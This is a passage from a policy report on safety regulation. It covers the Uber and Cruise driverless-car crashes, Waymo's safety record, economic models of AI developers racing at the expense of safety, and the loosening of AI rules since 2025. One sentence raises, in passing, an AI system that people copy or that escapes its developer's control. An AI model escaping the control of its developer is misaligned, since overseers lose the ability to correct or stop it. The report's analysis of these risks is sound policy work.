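Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and found a way to run both systems together.

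These braking choices relied on an alert person at the wheel, and Uber's management had weakened that protection. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The company said a new tablet had simplified the work and that smaller crews let it run more test cars. Uber gained from the savings, while other road users faced much of the extra danger. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in that field.

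Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Arizona's contribution to the crash is the hardest to establish. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a further factor, alongside the pedestrian's decision to cross in front of the car, possibly while impaired by drugs. Nobody in the state government had reviewed Uber's plans, but a review might not have helped. California's permit required trained operators who actively monitored the car, and Uber already trained its operators and banned phones, so an official who saw only the paperwork could have approved its plans. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules of this kind work.

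Pennsylvania's guidance, written with the Tempe crash in mind, deals more directly with what went wrong. A company that tests above 25 mph must put a second operator in the car or give a lone operator extra training. Companies can test without a permit, but all six companies testing there by 2019 had applied for one, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application.

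Arizona changed much less. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. An order he had signed 17 days before the crash required companies whose cars had nobody inside to confirm certain things in writing, such as that a car could stop safely if its software failed. The state had no process for checking these statements, and companies whose cars had an operator, like Uber's, did not have to submit a statement. In 2021 legislators put much of this order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Ducey's chief of staff told the Arizona Daily Star that the state had not been wrong to allow testing before it had answers to every safety question. He had a point, since companies can learn some things only on real roads, but that does not explain why the state asked so little about how they would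 protect people during testing.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

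On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the woman and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise later said that its software had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is often the safe thing to do after a minor collision, but here it made the accident worse.

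The DMV says the video Cruise showed it the next day ended at the first stop, and that nobody mentioned the second movement. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Like the aviation regulators who relied on Boeing, the DMV depended on the company for facts it needed to judge the danger.

Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the utilities commission. The lawyers concluded that the company had played or tried to play the full video for officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted it in three meetings. They could not determine which video the DMV saw.

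More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings, including some who briefed the officials. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions afterwards. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. Trade press coverage of the lawyers' findings, such as *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024), emphasised failed leadership and an "us-versus-them mentality" towards regulators.

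SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reported that the lawyers did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive officials. Some evidence supports them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, received the full video within hours, and Cruise discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police and fire departments. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had tried to influence a federal investigation by submitting a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging.

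The law firm's report also has gaps. The firm did not interview any of the officials or assess whether the cars were safe. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that GM was one of the firm's clients and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test driverless cars, because it considered the cars unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) notes that Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, recalled the software in 950 cars and lost its chief executive. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. S&P Global reports that GM cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market, so the crash may not have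 been the only reason.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in three settlements with state and federal authorities, while GM had put more than $10 billion into the company. Cruise's managers were not candid, even though the theory of franchise value predicts that the threat of losing that business would deter them far more than any fine. Boeing's managers also risked far more than they stood to gain. GM's shareholders bore much of the loss from Cruise. In February 2026 a federal court dismissed their remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, Paul, Weiss.

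### Waymo under the same rules

KQED reported at the time that the DMV's order left Waymo free to continue. Waymo had also tested under the same Arizona order as Uber. In November 2017, soon after Uber removed the second person from its cars, Waymo went further and began running some cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat.

Waymo's researchers have published the most detailed safety record in the industry. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, they compared the company's crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. They built the estimate from police records and adjusted it for unreported crashes and the kinds of streets Waymo uses. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

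These are large differences, but Waymo's own staff led the study, and the result depends on how well they estimated the human rate. The average driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars.

Insurance claims offer a partial check because they don't depend on police records. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars and found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo staff co-wrote this study too.

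Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. The United States has about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about 0.7 per 56.7 million. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would therefore have about an even chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death.

A low average collision rate can also hide a rare but serious fault. In September 2023 Cruise reported that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over their first million driverless miles. A few days later, a Cruise car dragged the woman in San Francisco.

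Waymo has made mistakes as well. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating the company after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar violations, some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing what the company described as minor injuries.

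Still, the firms behaved differently under the same light rules. Uber removed safeguards without adequately replacing them, and Cruise withheld a crucial fact from officials, while Waymo expanded for years without a comparable scandal. The rules alone cannot explain this, so each firm's incentives and culture must matter, though the cases do not show which incentives made the difference. Waymo had a rich parent company with a reputation to protect, but so did Cruise. Waymo had also worked on the technology for longer, and it may have been lucky. Investigators examined Uber and Cruise only because of serious accidents, so outsiders know less about how Waymo manages safety.

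### Federal rules since 2025

For years NHTSA relied on companies to volunteer information. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted the safety assessments it requested, about a quarter of the number that held testing permits in California. In 2021 the agency began requiring reports of crashes involving automated driving, which gave the authorities grounds to penalise Cruise for leaving out of its report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

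In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed that requirement. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. The agency said this removed needless paperwork, and companies must still report the most serious crashes. But Reuters reported that month that NHTSA was losing more than a quarter of its staff, which leaves fewer people to follow up on the reports.

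The federal government has also made it easier to put unusual vehicles on the road. In 2025 it extended an exemption programme for imported test vehicles to American-made ones. That August it used the programme to let Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, demonstrate vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox began offering free public rides in Las Vegas a month later. Texas, by contrast, tightened its rules in 2025 with a law that requires companies to get state authorisation before they run a commercial service without a human driver in the car.

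Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the driving, and began running some cars without one in January 2026. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of crashes confidential, whereas Waymo's are public. Outsiders can count Tesla's reported crashes, but they often cannot tell whether its software was to blame.

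## Why competing AI developers may choose speed over safety

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may cut safety work because they could gain so much by being first. If the first company to build a far more capable system can take most of the market, every month a developer spends on testing gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. This motive differs from that of the banks in earlier sections, which gambled when their owners had little left to lose.

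A serious accident with a powerful AI system might also end the profits of every developer, including the careful ones. By contrast, Waymo kept operating its self-driving cars after one of Uber's killed a pedestrian and after Cruise lost its permits. Caution protects a company less when the company still bears the risks its rivals take.

Most research on this problem uses formal models rather than records of what companies did. The models' results differ on whether competition makes AI more dangerous, largely because they rest on different assumptions about the prize for winning and the possible disaster.

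### A race between three firms

In an invented example, three firms compete for a prize worth 1. Each firm chooses what share of its effort, x, to put into speed and puts the rest into safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the three firms' total speed. The chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone equals the average of the three values of x.

At first, the law caps x at 0.2. All three firms choose that maximum, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 80 percent and each firm's expected payoff is a third of that, or about 0.27.

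Then the government lifts the cap. If one firm moves to 0.4 while the others stay at 0.2, it has half the total speed and so a 50 percent chance of winning. The chance of avoiding disaster drops to 73 percent. The firm's expected payoff is now 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37, a gain of 0.10, while its two rivals lose 0.08 each. The rivals have the same incentive to speed up, and the race continues until no firm can gain by going faster.

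To find that point, let S be the total speed of all N firms. One firm's expected prize is

(x/S) × (1 − S/N) = x/S − x/N

If one of N firms chooses speed x and all the firms' speeds add up to S, a small increase in x raises that firm's payoff by (S − x)/S² − 1/N per unit of speed. When all firms choose the same speed, S equals Nx, and the gain reaches zero at x = (N − 1)/N.

| | Share of effort on speed | Chance of avoiding disaster | Each firm's expected prize |
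|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms, cap of 0.2 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.27 |
| Two firms, no cap | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Three firms, no cap | 0.67 | 33% | 0.11 |
| Five firms, no cap | 0.80 | 20% | 0.04 |

Lifting the cap reduces each of the three firms' expected prize by more than half, even though each firm makes the best choice it can given what the others do. Unlike the owners of the chemical plant, who gained by leaving out their safety system, these firms lose money, and anyone outside the industry harmed by the disaster would be worse off too.

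The example leaves out any benefit from getting the technology sooner, so it exaggerates the case for going slowly. Under its assumptions, the firms would do best by agreeing to develop it at close to zero speed.

### The original model

The formal study of such races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), an Oxford University technical report published as a journal article in 2016. In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

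The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and e measures "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows its own capability or any rival's. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if that figure is above 1.

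Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for two other cases as well, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which all capabilities are public. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
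| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger rises with the number of competing teams and the hostility between them. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams know about each other's progress. A team that sees a rival close behind will cut its safety level to stay ahead, a risk it would have less reason to take if it knew nothing about its rivals' progress.

Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When skill matters little and hostility is low, it can be safer to make all capabilities public than to let each team know only its own.

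### Why firms may ask for rules and still race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though they expect AGI's arrival to leave them worse off.

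In the three-firm example, suppose a disaster would also wipe out each firm's existing business, which is worth as much as the prize. With this franchise value to protect, each firm reduces x from 0.67 to 0.33. Each can then expect to gain 0.22 from the prize but lose 0.33 from its existing business, an expected net loss of 0.11. Dropping out would be worse, because if the other two kept x at 0.33, the firm would have no chance of the prize and would still lose 0.22 on average. With only two firms in the race, each would choose an x of 0.25 and could expect to gain about 0.13.

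Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account of the research by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joins the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

With the cap of 0.2, the three firms that each expected to lose 0.11 would instead gain 0.07. Each would welcome a rule that binds all of them but would still race without one. This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. Bueno de Mesquita says that companies asking for common rules may be acting partly out of self-interest, because such rules ease the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals.

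Critics argue that established firms want rules that keep competitors out. In the model, having fewer competitors also makes the race safer, so this motive is hard to separate from a concern for safety. A licence that only large companies can afford might both protect their profits and reduce the risk of catastrophe. But it would also leave customers with less choice and higher prices, so lower risk alone doesn't show that the rule is worthwhile.

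Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Extra resources can also make the outcome safer if the number of firms is below a critical level, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above that level they increase the danger. Restricting access to computing power could therefore increase risk in an industry with few firms. They also argue that a cautious public project could help, partly because it might lead private firms to slow down.

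Firms racing to win most of a market also invest more than the benefit to society justifies, according to *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. That result concerns wasted money and financial instability rather than unsafe AI.

### How much racing might shorten development

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the race between AI developers. His model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

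In the model, delay has a benefit because safety knowledge grows with time. A company slows down only if another month of delay reduces the danger by enough to justify the wait. Under a common rule that maximises the three companies' joint payoff, the month must reduce the total danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the monthly discount rate. (The danger here is the sum of each month's risk, which can exceed 100 percent.)

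A company acting alone needs a larger reduction, for two reasons. Its delay protects all three companies, but it counts only the benefit to itself, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. It may also lose the prize to a rival, which adds another 7.5 points. In symbols, the company waits only if

reduction in danger per month of delay ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r the discount rate, κ how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

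The table shows how this affects the speed of development. The second row describes companies that compete for the prize but take into account the danger they create for everyone. Its figure of 37 months follows from Gan's formula.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
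| No prize for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Catastrophe risk is 69 percentage points higher when companies race than under the common rule. Two forces create this gap: the contest between companies and each company's disregard for some of the danger it adds. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap if Gan does it first, but only 39 percent if he first makes each company count all the danger it adds. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize.

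Gan says that his inputs describe a scenario and "are not estimates". The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's share of the gap falls to 69 percent when he removes the contest first, 20 percent when he removes it second, and 44 percent on average. He also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other forces cannot explain, and the model does not test whether real companies are racing for this reason.

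The common rule in the model is close to a complete halt. It looks attractive partly because the companies' payoffs leave out what they earn from customers along the way and what customers gain from better AI. The row with a limited delay is a more realistic guide to what a government might impose, and it still shows a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan also examined a rule that raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power without limiting speed. Racing companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Because the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but not speed, he expects companies to race as fast as before.

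### What a careful firm can achieve alone

If racing is bad for everyone, one company might try to set an example. In the three-firm race, if one firm keeps to the old cap of 0.2 after the government lifts it, its rivals choose 0.74, slightly more than before. The chance of disaster falls from 67 to 56 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the cap would bring. The careful firm's expected prize is 0.05, less than half of what it would get by racing.

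Gan gets a similar figure. When one of the three companies in his model slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce capability research from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what a rule binding all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more optimistic, because in their model a credible promise leads rivals to slow down, and every firm can benefit. Whether rivals speed up or slow down depends on how the prize is divided, which nobody has measured.

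By the same calculation, national rules would reduce the risk of disaster even if foreign competitors remained free, which counts against the argument that such rules are pointless. If a law holds two of the three firms to 0.2 and the third is abroad, the foreign firm chooses 0.70. The chance of disaster is 37 percent, compared with 67 percent in an open race. Each capped firm's expected prize rises slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12. But the foreign firm's rises from 0.11 to 0.40, which a government worried about national power may find unacceptable.

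### When danger makes firms hold back

In the models so far, each company chooses its speed once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap.

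Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and by 5 percent if they move only as fast as safety knowledge allows. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, it is more profitable for the two firms combined only if that risk is below 5 percent.

Above that point, both firms would do better by slowing down, but they may race anyway. A firm that pauses while its rival races loses ground without reducing the danger, because the leading firm's capability determines the risk. But restraint can also be stable, because each firm knows that if it jumps ahead, the other will race to catch up, so the lead would bring little profit and more danger. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

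At still higher levels of risk, permanent racing is no longer stable. A firm with a lead will pause to lower the danger, even if its rival is catching up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore conclude that firms may slow down without government intervention if the danger to their own profits is great enough. Restraint is also easier when safety knowledge advances faster and when firms care more about the future.

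Restraint is harder if firms can hide progress. When a new capability becomes visible only after a delay, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his colleagues found the reverse, that information about rivals can make restraint harder. In their model, a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms use what they see to punish a rival that races ahead. Gan also finds that openness helps. If every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the companies in his model would slow to the pace of the common rule. He adds that real publication is delayed, leaves some research private and also reaches foreign rivals.

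Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, argue that a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first and perhaps release it later. The products may share flaws. If a released product proves unsafe, its maker pays for part of the harm and withdraws it.

Suppose a product earns its maker 10 a year if it is safe and costs it 40 if it is not, and there is a 30 percent chance that it is unsafe. A firm that releases it now can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 in the first year and 0.7 × 10 = 7 in the second, for a total of 2. A firm that lets a rival release an identical product first takes no risk in the first year and can expect 7 in the second, minus whatever it loses by being late. It will wait unless being late costs it more than 5.

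Choi and colleagues find that if the advantage of being first is large enough, two competing firms both release too early when a flaw is fairly unlikely. As the risk rises, each firm instead waits too long for the other to experiment. At very high risk, neither releases early, and their joint profits do not suffer. A firm may also release early only because it expects its rival to do so, which Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out.

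The problem of too much waiting is less serious than it sounds, because it is measured by the firms' joint profits. When an unsafe product would do great harm to society, it is usually best for neither firm to release early, since waiting may protect the public even if it costs the firms money.

Choi and colleagues would correct the firms' joint incentives by making them liable for only part of the harm. If customers gain twice as much from a product as its maker earns, the maker receives a third of the total benefit and should bear a third of the damage. Full liability would make the maker too cautious. Partial liability would not stop the two firms from racing each other, so Choi and colleagues also see a case for direct rules when the advantage of being first is strong.

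### When competition rewards safety

An AI failure can hurt a business without being catastrophic. If a travel agency's chatbot gave customers wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency would face complaints and lose business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing businesses that buy access to the same AI model. Each can pay for extra safety training, which reduces the cost of accidents.

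A firm with lower costs can sell more and take customers from its rivals. In Tsoy's formula for two firms with fairly similar products, a firm that lowers its cost per sale from 0.50 to 0.40 raises its profit by 60 percent and cuts its rival's by 13 percent. It has no reason to care about the rival's loss, so it invests more in safety than would be best for the industry's combined profits. Competition encourages safety here, as it encouraged speed in the three-firm race, because a firm gains partly by taking business from others.

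The company that supplies an AI model may invest too little in safety because its safety training benefits every business that uses the model, but the fees it can negotiate don't capture the whole benefit. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for either the supplier or its customers raises investment in safety, though a very strict standard could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

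This is a strong reason to doubt that competition makes AI less safe in general, but Tsoy limits the claim to less serious errors. The businesses in the model pay for their accidents and can reduce them with more training data. Customers have little reason to choose one supplier over another based on the risk of a rare catastrophe that would hit everyone. Competition could therefore produce polite, reliable chatbots while companies spend too little on preventing disasters. Nuclear reactor owners faced a similar split between preventing breakdowns and preventing catastrophes.

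### An experiment on falling behind

Decision-makers in models calculate their best response, but real people may not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants race each other by repeatedly choosing between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

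Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Their risk was proportional to their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the following results are more likely to be due to chance than confirmed preregistered hypotheses would be.

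| Exploratory result | Coefficient | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | +84% | 0.002 |
| Same, without controlling for the player's first choice | 0.640 | +90% | 0.001 |
| Each step ahead, after both players chose Safe | −0.296 | −26% | 0.048 |
| Same, without controlling for the player's first choice | −0.238 | −21% | 0.113 |

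The response to the opponent is the clearer finding. It would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. The result for position in the race is much weaker because it isn't statistically significant without the control. It also doesn't apply to all players, since the estimates imply that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely for those who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The study's title overstates these results.

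Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people take more risks than they would alone. The unsafe option also paid more each round, which gave players a reason to choose it even without a race. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike the shared disaster in most of the models. The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's risky behaviour. It also gives some reason to doubt that a higher risk will by itself restrain them, as the work of Fudenberg and Koh would predict, but a study with a shared disaster would be a better test.

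### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about a failure.

| Model | Who pays for a failure | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team loses the prize | Usually more dangerous with more teams |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm, even one that drops out | More dangerous with more firms |
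| Gan | Every company loses its stake | Faster and more dangerous |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms lose all future profits | Racing at low risk, restraint at high risk |
| Choi and colleagues | The firm that released the product pays part, and the public bears the rest | Early release at low risk, waiting at higher risk |
| Tsoy | The business that uses the AI | More safety investment by those businesses |

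Waiting to learn from a rival's failure protects a firm only if the firm survives that failure. Choi and his colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot or a driverless car, but less so for an AI system that people can copy or that escapes its developer's control.

The results also depend on whether AI becomes safer over time. In Gan's model, each month of safety research reduces the danger of every later system. Without that learning, a delay only prolongs exposure to danger, and companies would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge keeps advancing while the firms pause. If researchers can learn how to control advanced systems only by building them, a pause would achieve less than either model suggests.

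Companies also have more reason to rush when arriving first brings a larger advantage. In Gan's scenario, a company that arrives a year before two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all arrive together. Rushing would bring less reward if customers could easily switch to a better model a few months later. Choi and his colleagues argue that early firms gain from user data, from AI that speeds up their own research and from customers who find it costly to switch.

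Finally, firms respond to the risk they perceive, which may not be the actual risk. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing stops being profitable for the two firms combined once the yearly risk reaches 5 percent. If the true risk is 8 percent but both firms believe it is 3 percent, they will race as if it were safe. Even firms that judge the risk correctly will count only their own lost profits. A disaster that would harm the public far more than the industry can therefore justify a rule even if the threat to profits is too small to restrain the firms.

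## Which controls on AI have been loosened since 2025

At the start of 2025, governments had few binding safety rules for powerful AI models. The United States had an executive order, while Colorado's AI law and most duties in the European Union's AI Act had not yet taken effect. Much of the loosening since then has removed or postponed duties that companies did not yet have to meet.

| Act or proposal | Kind of deregulation | Had the control taken effect? | Legal effect |
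|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the 2023 executive order (January 2025) | Repeal of safety regulation | Partly | Ended developers' duty to report |
| Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule (May 2025) | Closest to economic | No | Lifted planned limits on exports |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (July 2025) | Repeal of safety regulation | Some state laws had | None, because the Senate rejected it |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Attempt to remove state safety rules | Some state laws had | Binds federal agencies only |
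| White House framework (March 2026) | Proposal to override state safety rules | Some state laws had | None |
| Colorado's replacement law (May 2026) | Repeal of safety regulation | No | Binds companies, with lighter duties |
| Federal Trade Commission proposal (July 2026) | Proposal to override state safety rules | Some state laws had | None so far |
| EU omnibus law (July 2026) | Delay of safety regulation | No | Gives companies 12 to 16 more months |

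Neither American nor European law required a licence to release a general-purpose model, so there was no approval process to speed up. There was also little supervision to weaken. A small unit in the Commerce Department tests AI models, but only if their developers agree. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises its clients that Congress will ask how recent changes in leadership and staffing have affected the unit's capacity and independence.

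### What President Trump repealed in 2025

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy, classes the order as applying mainly to government. The order placed two main duties on companies. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. Cloud-computing companies had to report foreign customers who trained large models.

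The Commerce Department began collecting information from AI developers in early 2024 under President Biden's executive order, but it never completed the rules that would have made such reports routine. The order also did not allow officials to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which required only his signature. This ended developers' duty to inform the government but did not remove any duty to take precautions.

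In May 2025 the Commerce Department also withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The rule would have capped exports of AI chips to many countries and controlled exports of the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). Its purpose was national security, but it was closer to an economic control than a safety rule because it limited where companies could sell.

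### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who argued that an executive order cannot block states.

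DeSantis was right that the order does not immediately displace state laws. It binds federal officials, and companies must still obey state laws until a court or Congress overrides them. The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* lists several other parts of the order as stalled that spring, including the Commerce Department's review of which state laws were onerous.

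In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework of recommendations to Congress. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but does not override any state law. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC's theory is that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law. Even a final statement would only set out the FTC's view, which a court could reject.

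These moves are much weaker than the 2004 ruling that freed national banks from state lending laws without any new statute. But pressure can still lead a state to change its own law. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to guard against discrimination when using AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The state had already postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

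No court had ruled on the lawsuits by then, so the federal government got a weaker law without having to prove its case. It is uncertain how much the lawsuits contributed, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it and companies had lobbied against it for two years.

### Europe loosened and tightened within a week

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling medical devices. Companies must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. The omnibus law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were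 late.

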